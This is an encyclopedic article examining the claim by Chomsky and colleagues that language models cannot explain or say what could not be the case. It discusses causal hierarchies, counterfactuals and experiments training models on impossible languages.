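# Whether language models can explain: the critique that they cannot say what could not be the case

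## The claim that language models cannot explain

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, are language models trained further to answer questions. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these models can explain anything or only describe and predict. The best-known statement of the sceptical view is *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), published in The New York Times on March 8, 2023. It calls the new chatbots marvels of machine learning but argues that they lack the most critical capacity of any intelligence. Chomsky is a founder of modern linguistics, Roberts is a professor of linguistics, and Watumull directs work on artificial intelligence at a technology company.

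In their central sentence, the critics distinguish two abilities. The first is stating what is, was or will be the case. This is description and prediction, which they regard as the core of machine learning. The second is stating "what is not the case and what could and could not be the case", which supplies the ingredients of explanation. They say the programs lack this ability. For this argument, an explanation is an account of why something is so that also covers what would have happened otherwise and what could not have happened.

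### The apple

Suppose someone holds an apple and lets it go. "The apple falls" describes the event. "The apple will fall if I open my hand", spoken a moment earlier, would have been a prediction. Both can be true and useful, but neither gives a reason. An explanation adds a general claim, that any such object would fall, and a cause, such as the force of gravity or the curvature of space-time. Naming the cause also implies a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Here, the counterfactual is that the apple would not have fallen without gravity.

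Someone who has watched a thousand apples fall can predict the next fall about as well as a physicist can. But observations of falls on earth aren't enough to work out how fast an apple would drop somewhere nobody has watched one fall, such as the moon. A physicist can calculate that from the law of gravitation and the moon's mass and radius.

Chomsky and his co-authors do not require an explanation to be correct. Aristotle's theory that apples fall because the earth is their natural place is possible, but it raises the question of why the earth is their natural place. Einstein's theory that mass bends space-time seems much less probable, but it tells us more. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they hold that science seeks powerful and improbable theories, and they call successful prediction without explanation pseudoscience. People propose explanations and criticise them, which gradually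 limits what they can rationally consider. On this view, a learning program has no such limit, so it can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round.

Chomsky and colleagues' most specific prediction of failure concerns the English sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is so stubborn that others cannot talk to him. A program that relies on resemblance might read it like "John ate", which means that John ate something or other, and conclude that John is too stubborn to talk to somebody or other. They wrote that a program "may well" make this mistake, but they did not report testing one. The only exchange with ChatGPT that they printed is about the morality of making Mars habitable.

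Readers noticed the missing test. In *chomsky on chatgpt link*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong replied to the apple passage that anyone who has spent time with ChatGPT knows it is capable of causal explanation. This is a fair report of what the program writes, but it leaves open whether the model is explaining or reciting, because sentences about apples and gravity are common in its training text. A better test would use a case whose answer is not in that text, or would examine how the model arrives at what it writes.

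### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate text generation with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In their simplified vocabulary of four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and repeats the process, which is how a chatbot produces all its text. If the program draws "all", the next word is "the" with probability 0.77.

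The conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. This bears on the essay's complaint, because the probabilities can mark a continuation as very unlikely but not as impossible. Yet a model can also write "that could not happen", and in some contexts this may be the most probable sentence. Researchers who want to know whether a model separates the impossible from the unlikely can therefore examine the probability it gives to a description of something impossible, or the answer it writes when asked, and the two may not agree.

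Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next token at each position in a very large body of text, and developers adjust the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In instruction tuning, they train the model further on questions and commands paired with correct responses. In preference alignment, people mark the better of two responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind.

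The quantity that pretraining reduces is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

- probability 1/2: surprisal −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit
- probability 1/4: surprisal −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits
- probability 1/8: surprisal −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits

The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Perplexity converts the average surprisal per token into an equivalent number of equally likely choices. If a model averages 2 bits per token, its perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if there were four such choices at every step. A text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 gives the same result, since 1 bit and 3 bits average to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity also depends on how a program splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise using it mainly to compare models that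 split text in the same way.

Surprisal and perplexity measure how expected a string of words is, not how likely the statement is to be true. "The moon is made of green cheese" may well have lower surprisal than an accurate sentence about the moon's mantle. A model can therefore hallucinate, which means that it fluently and confidently states something false or baseless, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Pretraining favours predictable, coherent text but does not enforce truth.

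A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Zhong (2026), in *Chain-of-thought reasoning, reinforcement learning*, takes an example from a benchmark of word problems, in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. A chain of thought might first state that half of 48 is 24, then that 48 plus 24 is 72. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so writing out the steps gives the model more computation before it answers.

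A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits these models, and the practice of using more computation on each answer, with a massive step in performance from the end of 2024. The training uses problems whose answers a program can check. In an example from the lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, the model must add up all the primes below 20, and it receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77, whatever steps precede it. The essay predates these models, and its description of machine learning as a search for statistical patterns fits pretraining better than this kind of training.

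### What "could not" can mean

People use "cannot" for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten examples, including that nothing can travel faster than light, that nobody can be both a bachelor and married, and that a chess player cannot castle while the king is in check. A speaker can accept such a sentence in one sense and reject it in another. The essay's phrase "could not be the case" covers at least four senses without separating them.

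| Sense of "could not" | Example | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Not a possible human language | A language that always puts "not" in the third position after the verb | The human language faculty, on Chomsky's theory |
| Against the laws of nature | A released apple that hangs in the air with nothing to hold it | Physics |
| Contradictory in logic or mathematics | A largest prime number | Proof |
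| Conceptually senseless | Drinking a glass of cold laptops | The meanings of the words |

Chomsky's theory of language is that an innate universal grammar limits which languages children can acquire. An impossible language is an artificial language built on rules that, according to a linguistic theory, no human language could have. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) restate the essay's position in *Large language models are not about natural language* and distinguish two kinds of rule. They argue that the rules of every human language apply to phrases nested inside phrases, and that none works by counting words in sequence.

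An adult could follow the counting rule in the table as a puzzle, but the claim is that no child could learn it as a first language. "Could not" here describes a limit of the human species, and a machine without that limit isn't thereby wrong about the world. The limit matters to Chomsky because he judges language models as theories of human language. In an email interview that April (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, 2023), he said that the models do "just as well" with impossible languages. He compared this to a physicist whose theory lists things that happen and things that can't, without distinguishing them.

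A sentence can be ungrammatical without belonging to an impossible language. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compare endings to a sentence about John, who was craving a glass of something. "Cold water" is normal. "Water cold" breaks a rule of English, although Spanish speakers routinely put the adjective there. "Cold tears" is grammatical but strange, and "cold laptops" is grammatical but can't describe a drink. They tested eight models on fifty sentences of each kind. In every model, sentences like the laptop one raised surprisal more than ungrammatical ones did. In seven of the eight, sentences like the tears one were statistically indistinguishable from ungrammatical ones. High surprisal alone therefore does not show whether a sentence breaks a rule of grammar or describes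 something strange or impossible.

A hovering apple would violate the laws of physics, but describing one involves no contradiction, and philosophers disagree about whether those laws could have been different. Assuming that there is a largest prime does lead to a contradiction, which can be found by reasoning alone.

The flat earth is a different kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives it as an example of something conceptually possible, though the evidence counts against it. The Sherlock Holmes line that Chomsky and colleagues quote, about eliminating the impossible, also depends on evidence. A suspect "cannot" be the killer given what the detective knows, even if physics and logic would both have allowed it.

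Judging a counterfactual is related to saying what could not be the case, but it often requires less. On the usual philosophical account, "if P had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the possible situations with P that are closest to the actual one. Judging "Had the alarm rung, she would have woken" requires considering one altered morning, and the judgment implies little about what could never happen.

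Laws connect explanation with impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the law that nothing moves faster than light with the accident, if it is one, that no emerald has ever decorated a royal crown. The law would still have held if the universe had contained more objects, whereas the generalisation about emeralds would have failed if some past ruler had dressed differently. Someone who knows which regularities are laws knows what to hold fixed when supposing a change. The apple example is even more demanding, because it involves supposing that gravity itself is absent.

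### The claims that evidence can test

According to the essay, these programs are "by design" incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible. This raises the question of whether a system trained to predict can, in principle, hold explanations at all. Experiments alone will not answer that question, but they can test three of the essay's claims.

The critique's most precise claim is that models learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the online essay linked these words to their own 2020 study, which used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer on which ChatGPT runs. Tests of the claim train new models on ordinary text and on systematically altered text, then compare how quickly and how far perplexity falls.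 Researchers still dispute the results. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) cites several papers in which models learn possible languages more efficiently, while *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages.

The claim that language models cannot tell the possible from the impossible is broader, and the evidence that would refute it depends on the sense of "could not". For physical and conceptual impossibility, researchers can measure a model's surprisal on matched descriptions of likely, unlikely and impossible events, or ask the model directly whether an event is possible. In mathematics the standard is higher and clearer, because the model must correctly prove that something could not be the case, for example that no object of a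 certain kind exists. Results about language learning do not show whether a model can tell the possible from the impossible, since a model might easily learn an impossible language and still answer correctly that no human community speaks anything like it.

The claim that machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws" is the hardest to test, because a model may state a law that plays no part in how it reaches its answers, or rely on a regularity it never states. Questions about causes and counterfactuals test what a model states. To test what it relies on, researchers can train a model on data such as the paths of moving bodies and check whether its predictions follow the underlying law. They can also trace a hallucination back to the process inside the network that produced it. Reasoning models also provide a chain of thought as evidence, but a well-argued chain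 counts in a model's favour only if the answer depends on its steps.

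## Whether a system trained to predict can hold explanations

Chomsky and colleagues did not set out their case as a formal argument. Put into steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. An explanation covers what would have happened otherwise and what could not have happened.
2. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
3. A system trained only to predict learns correlations in its data and nothing about the causes behind them.
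4. Correlations do not settle what would have happened otherwise or what could not have happened.
5. Such a system can also learn anything at all, so it rules nothing out.
6. Therefore a language model cannot explain.

The first four steps, if all true, would be enough to establish the conclusion. The claim that the system can learn anything is a separate argument for it.

The claim that developers train language models only to predict is true of pretraining but not of the later training of chatbots and reasoning models. A critic could answer that these models still produce text by predicting one token at a time. The argument therefore depends mostly on what an explanation requires, what can be settled with data, and what a model can learn by predicting.

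### What counts as an explanation

The opening step has good support in the philosophy of science. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that an explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand would not have caused the storm. Low air pressure helps explain it, because the storm would probably not have formed under high pressure. Woodward's condition is weaker than the one in the 2023 essay, since it requires counterfactuals but not a judgment about what is impossible.

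Chomsky and colleagues, following Karl Popper, prize theories that are improbable because they assert a lot. "All apples fall, and in a vacuum they fall as fast as feathers" rules out more than "all apples fall". As a matter of logic, adding a condition can never make a claim more probable (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). A theory that rules out more can fail in more ways, so it deserves more credit when it survives a test.

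The essay contrasts this with systems that "trade merely in probabilities", but those are probabilities of the next token, not the probability that a theory is true. After a question about Einstein, the sentence "mass bends space-time" is likely, however improbable the theory is in Popper's sense. Training on probable text therefore does not stop a model from stating improbable theories. It might stop a model from finding a theory that nobody has written down, but that claim would need separate evidence.

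Charles Sanders Peirce used the term abduction for inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained, though a sprinkler would also explain the wet lawn. In 1965 Gilbert Harman popularised a related idea, inference to the best explanation, in which the reasoner also compares candidate explanations. Footprints by the window and a missing laptop might mean a burglary, or a friend who borrowed the laptop and left by the window. A broken lock favours the burglary, but an apologetic message from the friend would overturn that conclusion, so the reasoner has to be ready to revise it.

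### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the mathematics behind the claim that correlations do not settle counterfactuals. He sorts questions into three levels, from lowest to highest. Association concerns what one observation reveals about another, intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different in a past case. Pearl states in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one.

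*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented disease that looks very different at each of the three levels. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant, and only they show a certain symptom. Physicians usually give a drug to patients with the symptom. Among patients who take the drug, it saves every resistant patient and kills all the others.

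| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of patients in the records survived? | 74% of the treated, 32% of the untreated |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone, or no one, took the drug? | 25% if everyone did, 40% if no one did |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would have lived with the drug? | About 2% |

The records make the drug look excellent because about three quarters of the people who took it were resistant. An experiment that assigned the drug at random would expose the mistake. No experiment could directly measure the 2%, since nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it only because they wrote down all the equations behind the example.

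They also proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost every system of causes, data from one level leave questions at higher levels open. More data of the same kind or more computing power would not answer them.

Many different causal structures can produce the same data. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers a set of variables that always agree, all 0 or all 1 with equal chances. One variable is the source, and the others copy it directly or through a chain of other variables. With ten variables there are 10⁹ possible arrangements, all of which produce exactly the same observations. Experiments can distinguish them. Forcing one variable to 0 sets everything downstream of it to 0 and leaves the rest random, so a series of such tests reveals which variable copies which.

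### A case that experiments cannot settle

Imagine a box with a switch X on the outside, a lamp Y on top and a coin U hidden inside. Each can be 0 or 1. Chance sets the switch and the coin, each with probability 1/2. There are two theories of how the lamp works:

- Model A: Y = X xor U. The lamp is on (1) when the switch and the coin differ, and off (0) when they match.
- Model B: Y = U. The lamp follows the coin, and the switch does nothing.

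| X (switch) | U (hidden coin) | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has probability 1/4. Under either model, an observer who sees only the switch and the lamp finds each of the four combinations of X and Y a quarter of the time. An experimenter who holds the switch at 0 or at 1 finds the lamp on in half of the trials. Forcing the lamp on or off gives the experimenter no information about the switch. The two models therefore agree on every observation and on every intervention on X and Y.

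Suppose that on one occasion the switch was at 0 and the lamp was off. Would the lamp have been on if the switch had been at 1? Under both models, the coin must have been 0. With the coin still at 0 and the switch at 1, Model A gives 1 xor 0 = 1, so the lamp would have been on, while Model B gives 0, so it would still have been off.

Emadi proves that the ambiguity grows with the size of the system. With m separate boxes, each of which might work either way, 2ᵐ models predict the same results for every experiment that fixes switches and lamps. For twenty boxes, that is more than a million models, and choosing the right one requires twenty bits of information that no such experiment provides.

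So nobody, not even a physicist with unlimited time in the laboratory, can learn the answer from any amount of data on X and Y alone. This makes the example a poor argument against language models in particular. People get past the obstacle by making assumptions or by finding other information, such as by opening the box to look at the coin or measuring another cause. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes a case in which data on a second cause exclude a model like A. Suppose the lamp also needs a battery. When the battery is missing, flipping the switch changes nothing, so flipping the switch cannot always change the lamp.

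The example also does not prove that a trained network cannot contain model A. A network could contain either model, and one that contained A would answer the counterfactual question with a definite 1. The mathematics limits only what the data can justify, but Chomsky and colleagues need to show a limit on what a system can represent, because they say that these programs are incapable of explanation by design.

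### Causal facts in text

Some critics draw the stronger conclusion from Pearl's levels. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), any system that learns only from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and this class includes virtually all current language models. The same paper allows a large exception for supplementary causal knowledge. A language model learns about aspirin from reports of clinical trials, pharmacology textbooks and people's remarks about what would have happened if they had taken a pill earlier, rather than from a table of who took it and who recovered. The model only observes these texts, but many of them describe interventions and counterfactuals. Emadi likewise notes that the result about learning from observation does not directly apply when a test gives the learner a causal graph or a story.

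Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem but remain sceptical. Their example is the effect of altitude on temperature. Someone could learn it by collecting measurements from many towns and mountains and inferring which variable drives the other, or by reading the encyclopedia article. In their terms, the article comes from a second causal system, a "meta" model, whose ordinary observations already contain the answers to interventional questions about altitude and temperature. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error, which would make the model a causal parrot. This would also explain its mistakes, since text contains falsehoods too.

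"Causal Parrots" conjectures that language models repeat causal facts from their training text. Proving this would require identifying the process that put those facts into the text, and showing that they were the best available answers by the measure used in training. The paper describes both tasks as infeasible or at least extremely difficult, and it tests only whether models give the right answers. One of its tests fits the conjecture badly. After a few worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered every question about chains of causes among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, although its training text would not have contained facts about them. A defender could say that GPT-4 had picked up from text the general rule that causes form chains, and applied it. But applying a general rule to a new case goes well beyond repeating facts.

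Zečević and colleagues also suggest that by understanding, people mean learning from measurements, which reading an article about the subject doesn't involve. Almost everyone who can explain why mountaintops are cold would fail that standard, because they learned the explanation from a teacher or a book. A fairer test, for both people and language models, is whether they can say what would happen in a case their sources left out.

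### Stochastic core, abductive appearance

A different objection, from Floridi and colleagues, is that language models produce text that reads like abduction but don't produce it by abduction. When a model is asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, its answer lists a weak battery and thickened oil, then gives the battery as the more likely cause, much as a mechanic's answer would. But in their account, the model is drawing probable words from patterns in what people have written about cars, including the habit of ending with the most likely cause. They call this a stochastic core with an abductive appearance.

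They also draw on a distinction, which they trace to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. A language model helps with discovery because it can list hypotheses that a person might miss, but it does not test them against the world unless someone connects it to a tool or a person who does. The result is what they call over-abduction, in which the model tends to offer an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information.

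Floridi and colleagues answer five objections, which come from opposite directions. Some critics think the comparison with abduction is too generous, since a model infers nothing and often writes nonsense. Floridi and colleagues reply that they claim only that the output resembles abduction. The resemblance is systematic, because the training text is full of human explanations, and it grows as models improve.

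Others object that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. Defenders of the critique reply that a model may have been trained on many similar problems, and that small changes in format can make it fail. Much of their evidence for this comes from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and is now dated. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The organisers set new problems every year, so memorised solutions would not have been enough.

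Another objection is that abduction depends on knowledge of causes, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues concede that a model asked what might cause smoke answers "fire" in the causal sense, because it has learned the causal relation as an association between words. But they say it has no experience of smoke or fire.

The last objection is that the analysis covers only models that work by completing text. The critics answer that GPT-5.1, the leading model when they wrote, still worked that way, since its hidden reasoning consists of more tokens. They add that a future model with a real "abduction engine" would confirm that current models have none. This reply makes their thesis hard to refute, because they can say that a model that succeeds by predicting tokens only appears to explain, and treat success by any added method as proof that prediction was not enough.

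The weak point is the inference from how a model emits text to what it computes beforehand. The random draw comes at the end, when the program picks one token from a list of probabilities. If a model reasons at all, it does so in the computation that produces the list. Floridi and colleagues themselves give the example of a man who wears a suit exactly on the days when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes seem random to an onlooker but are fully predictable to anyone who knows about the coin, so whether a process counts as stochastic depends on the level at which one describes it. Similarly, a system that draws tokens at random might also contain a working model of car batteries, and calling the system "stochastic" would not settle whether it does.

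They also admit that they use "explanation" in its everyday sense, without a formal theory. They allow that a language model's explanations may "perhaps implicitly" agree with a causal model, because language encodes causal information. Their point about justification is stronger. Harman's reasoner compares candidate explanations and gives up the favourite when new evidence arrives, so a system that only proposes explanations does half of what that reasoner does.

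### What prediction can lead a system to learn

Training rewards a network for predicting well but doesn't specify how it should do so. The network can memorise patterns, or it can build an internal model of whatever produces the data. The claim that prediction teaches only correlations therefore doesn't follow from the training goal.

A small experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a system trained to predict can learn a model of what it predicts. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes how Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered that representation directly, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the range of its training data. So the network was using the representation, and could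 correctly answer a small counterfactual question about which moves would be legal if a square were different. Othello has few rules and no exceptions, so the result establishes only that training on prediction can produce such a model, not that a chatbot has one of gravity.

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, proved a more general result about agents that must keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They measure an agent by its regret, the difference between its expected payoff and that of the best possible policy. They showed that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. With zero regret, the reconstruction is exact.

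The proof works by watching for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Take an agent that bets on whether a lamp will be on and wins if it is right. The lamp is normally on with an unknown probability θ, below one half, so the agent bets on "off". Now an experimenter announces that with probability q the lamp will be forced on, and otherwise left alone. As q rises, a perfect agent switches its bet when "on" and "off" become equally likely:

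q + (1 − q)θ = 1/2

If the agent switches at q = 1/3, then θ must be 1/4, so the experimenter has learned a fact about the lamp from the agent's bets alone. Repeating the procedure with another variable held at 0, and then at 1, shows whether that variable affects the lamp and by how much. Richens and Everitt show that for almost all environments this kind of test recovers every cause that affects the payoff, including causes the agent never observes.

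Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that performed equally well would need the same knowledge.

This result answers the claim that no predictor could ever hold a causal model, but it is conditional on the agent coping with a range of changes that covers every variable in the environment, and it does not show that any language model does. Training for good performance may also fail to produce the causal model if the training data do not contain enough information to identify it. The proof does not cover tasks in which the agent's own decision affects the outcome through the environment. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend to these, and *A Unifying Perspective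 on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. The guaranteed model also reaches only Pearl's second level, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still be unable to tell whether the lamp in the sealed box would have been on.

Two well-known replies to Chomsky defend statistical models as scientific theories. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, argued that languages are contingent results of history and evolution, and that a probabilistic model with many parameters may be the right kind of theory for them. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that a trained language model is itself a precise theory of language, which researchers can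 compare with rival theories by how well each fits the data. Both replies weaken the charge that prediction without simple laws is pseudoscience, but they do less to show that a model explains anything to the people who use it.

Richens and Everitt cite a finding that the protein-structure program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without improving scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. Beisbart is more open to the idea that the program provides understanding, or even has some, but treats the question as unsettled. Richens and Everitt suggest that if a system is robust enough, researchers should be able to extract a readable causal model from it, which a person could use as an explanation. They have done this only for simulated environments with a handful of variables.

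### Whether a learner that can learn anything explains nothing

The remaining argument is that language models are "unlimited in what they can learn" and so rule nothing out.

The critics are right that a procedure that would fit any data equally well gives no reason why the data are one way and not another. But this describes the procedure before training, and the critics apply it to the trained system. A program that can learn any bias in a coin rules out nothing before it has seen a toss. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, it estimates the chance of heads at 0.9 and gives less than one chance in 10²³ to 50 or fewer heads in the next 100 tosses. This is a risky prediction in Popper's sense, because those 100 tosses could refute it. Similarly, a trained language model that gives high probability to some continuations must give low probability to others, because the probabilities sum to one.

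The essay's example of the flat earth doesn't distinguish machines from people either, since some people have sincerely believed that the earth is flat and others that it is round. The important question is whether a learner that has encountered the evidence can say why one of these theories is wrong.

The sealed box partly supports the critics. When two models fit all the data, only an assumption or outside information can favour one of them, so a learner with no preferences of its own could not choose from the data alone. Neural networks do have preferences. A network may be able to represent almost any pattern and still learn some much more readily than others, depending on its design and training. Richens and Everitt point out that such preferences can be enough for good decisions in many practical settings. These preferences need not match a human child's, and the mathematics of causation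 gives no reason to expect them to.

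## Training models on languages humans could not have

A network's biases show in how quickly it learns different patterns. In 2023, Chomsky and his co-authors claimed that language models learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily. Quanta Magazine (2025) observed that this criticism sounds contradictory at first, because the supposed flaw is that the models learn too well.

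To test the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, researchers alter every sentence of a large text by a rule that no human language uses. They then train one network on the original text and another of the same design on the altered version. If perplexity falls as fast and as far on the altered text as on the original, the claim holds for that rule and that network design.

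The table shows rules that *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) applied to English. Most of the rules move tokens, which can be pieces of words. For example, the program used in the paper splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and these pieces can end up far apart.

| Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." |
|---|---|
| No change | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
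| Random shuffle: a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle: one scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle: the same reordering within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd: every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
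| Partial reversal: everything after a marker R runs backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb ending as a separate marker S, right after the verb | He clean S his very messy bookshelf . |
| Verb ending four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The language with the marker right after the verb is a control. It works much like English, and it lets researchers isolate the effect of counting four words. The control for the reversed languages inserts the marker R at a random place and changes nothing else.

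Someone who knows the rule can undo every change in the table except the random shuffle. A sentence altered by a reversible rule carries the same information as the original, so a perfect predictor would reach the same perplexity on both. Any gap between real networks trained on the two versions therefore arises because one version is harder for that kind of network to learn. A random shuffle, however, adds unpredictability that no learner could remove. Nine different tokens can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 orders, so shuffling a nine-token sentence can add up to log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits of surprisal, or about 2 bits per token.

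### What people do with an impossible grammar

There is little evidence for the human half of the comparison. As Kallini and Potts point out, it would be deeply unethical to raise children on an impossible language, so the experiments use adults who already speak a real one. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) describes two such experiments.

In 1993 Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. Everyone learned the parts that resembled real languages. Only the ordinary adults eventually learned the unnatural rules that still referred to sentence structure, such as swapping subject and verb to make a sentence negative. Nobody learned a rule that marked emphasis on the third word. The researchers concluded that Christopher relied on his language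 faculty alone, while the others could also use general reasoning.

Ten years later Musso, Moro and colleagues taught native German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese along with unnatural ones. Under the unnatural rules, the word for "not" came after the third word of the sentence, and speakers formed a question by reversing the word order of the whole statement. The learners mastered both kinds of rule, though they responded faster on the real ones. In brain scans, activity in Broca's area, a region long associated with language, rose as the learners improved on the real rules and fell as they improved on the unnatural ones.

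The two experiments had conflicting results on whether adults can learn a rule that requires counting to three, but both found that people treat such a rule differently from ordinary grammar. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition rely mainly on that difference. Their theory is about children acquiring a first language, which neither experiment observed.

### From recurrent networks to GPT-2

Mitchell and Bowers carried out the experiment that the 2023 essay linked to. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. In each altered version of the text, a sentence began normally and changed at a random point. The rest of the sentence then ran backwards, or one word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed, or every remaining word was replaced with an unrelated one according to a fixed list.

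Mitchell and Bowers then tested whether the network preferred the verb form that agreed with the subject, such as "barks" rather than "bark" after "the dog". Guessing would give 50%. The network scored 79.3% on ordinary English, 79.3% with reversal, 75.6% with replaced words and 73.2% with repetition, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They concluded that the network had no bias towards the kinds of grammar that human languages use.

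The result is narrower than the claim the essay drew from it. With only a handful of training runs and a standard error of 4.6 points on the repetition language, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of several points. It also tested only one feature of grammar, and only after training had ended, so it could not show whether a network learned one language much more slowly before reaching the same final score on both.

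To study the course of learning, Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 transformer with about 117 million parameters, from scratch on BabyLM, a collection of English meant to resemble the language a child encounters. They ran the training five times for each language. Differences appeared after about 500 steps, and the control had the lowest perplexity in every group of languages. The random shuffle was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which became easier as the groups of tokens got smaller. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the languages with displaced verb endings came closer still.

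Because those last differences were so small, the team also measured the surprisal of the verb endings themselves. It was lowest when the ending came right after the verb. The networks also learned to predict an ending four tokens or four words later, but less well, and they did better when the distance was counted in tokens than in words. The networks process text as tokens, so in this respect the rules that are simple for them differ from those that are simple for people.

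The researchers then ran the same sentence opening through each network twice, once with a singular subject and once with a plural one, and copied internal values from the plural run into the singular run to see whether the predicted ending changed. In all three versions, information about number stayed at the position of the subject through roughly the first three layers, then moved to the position just before the ending. The networks that had to count solved the problem the same way as the control network, but the control network learned the solution sooner.

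The paper won a best paper prize at the 2024 Association for Computational Linguistics conference, and many readers took it as a refutation of the essay. The paper does refute "equal facility" for this network and these languages taken together, but the largest gaps come from the shuffles, which least resemble any rule of grammar a linguist would propose.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 and human languages share a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. In "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", "cleans" makes a household object likely, and "bookshelf" follows a few words later. Shuffling the whole sentence scatters such pairs, shuffling words within groups of three moves them only slightly, and reversing the sentence keeps neighbouring words adjacent. GPT-2's perplexities roughly follow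 this order, from highest for the full shuffle to lowest for the reversal.

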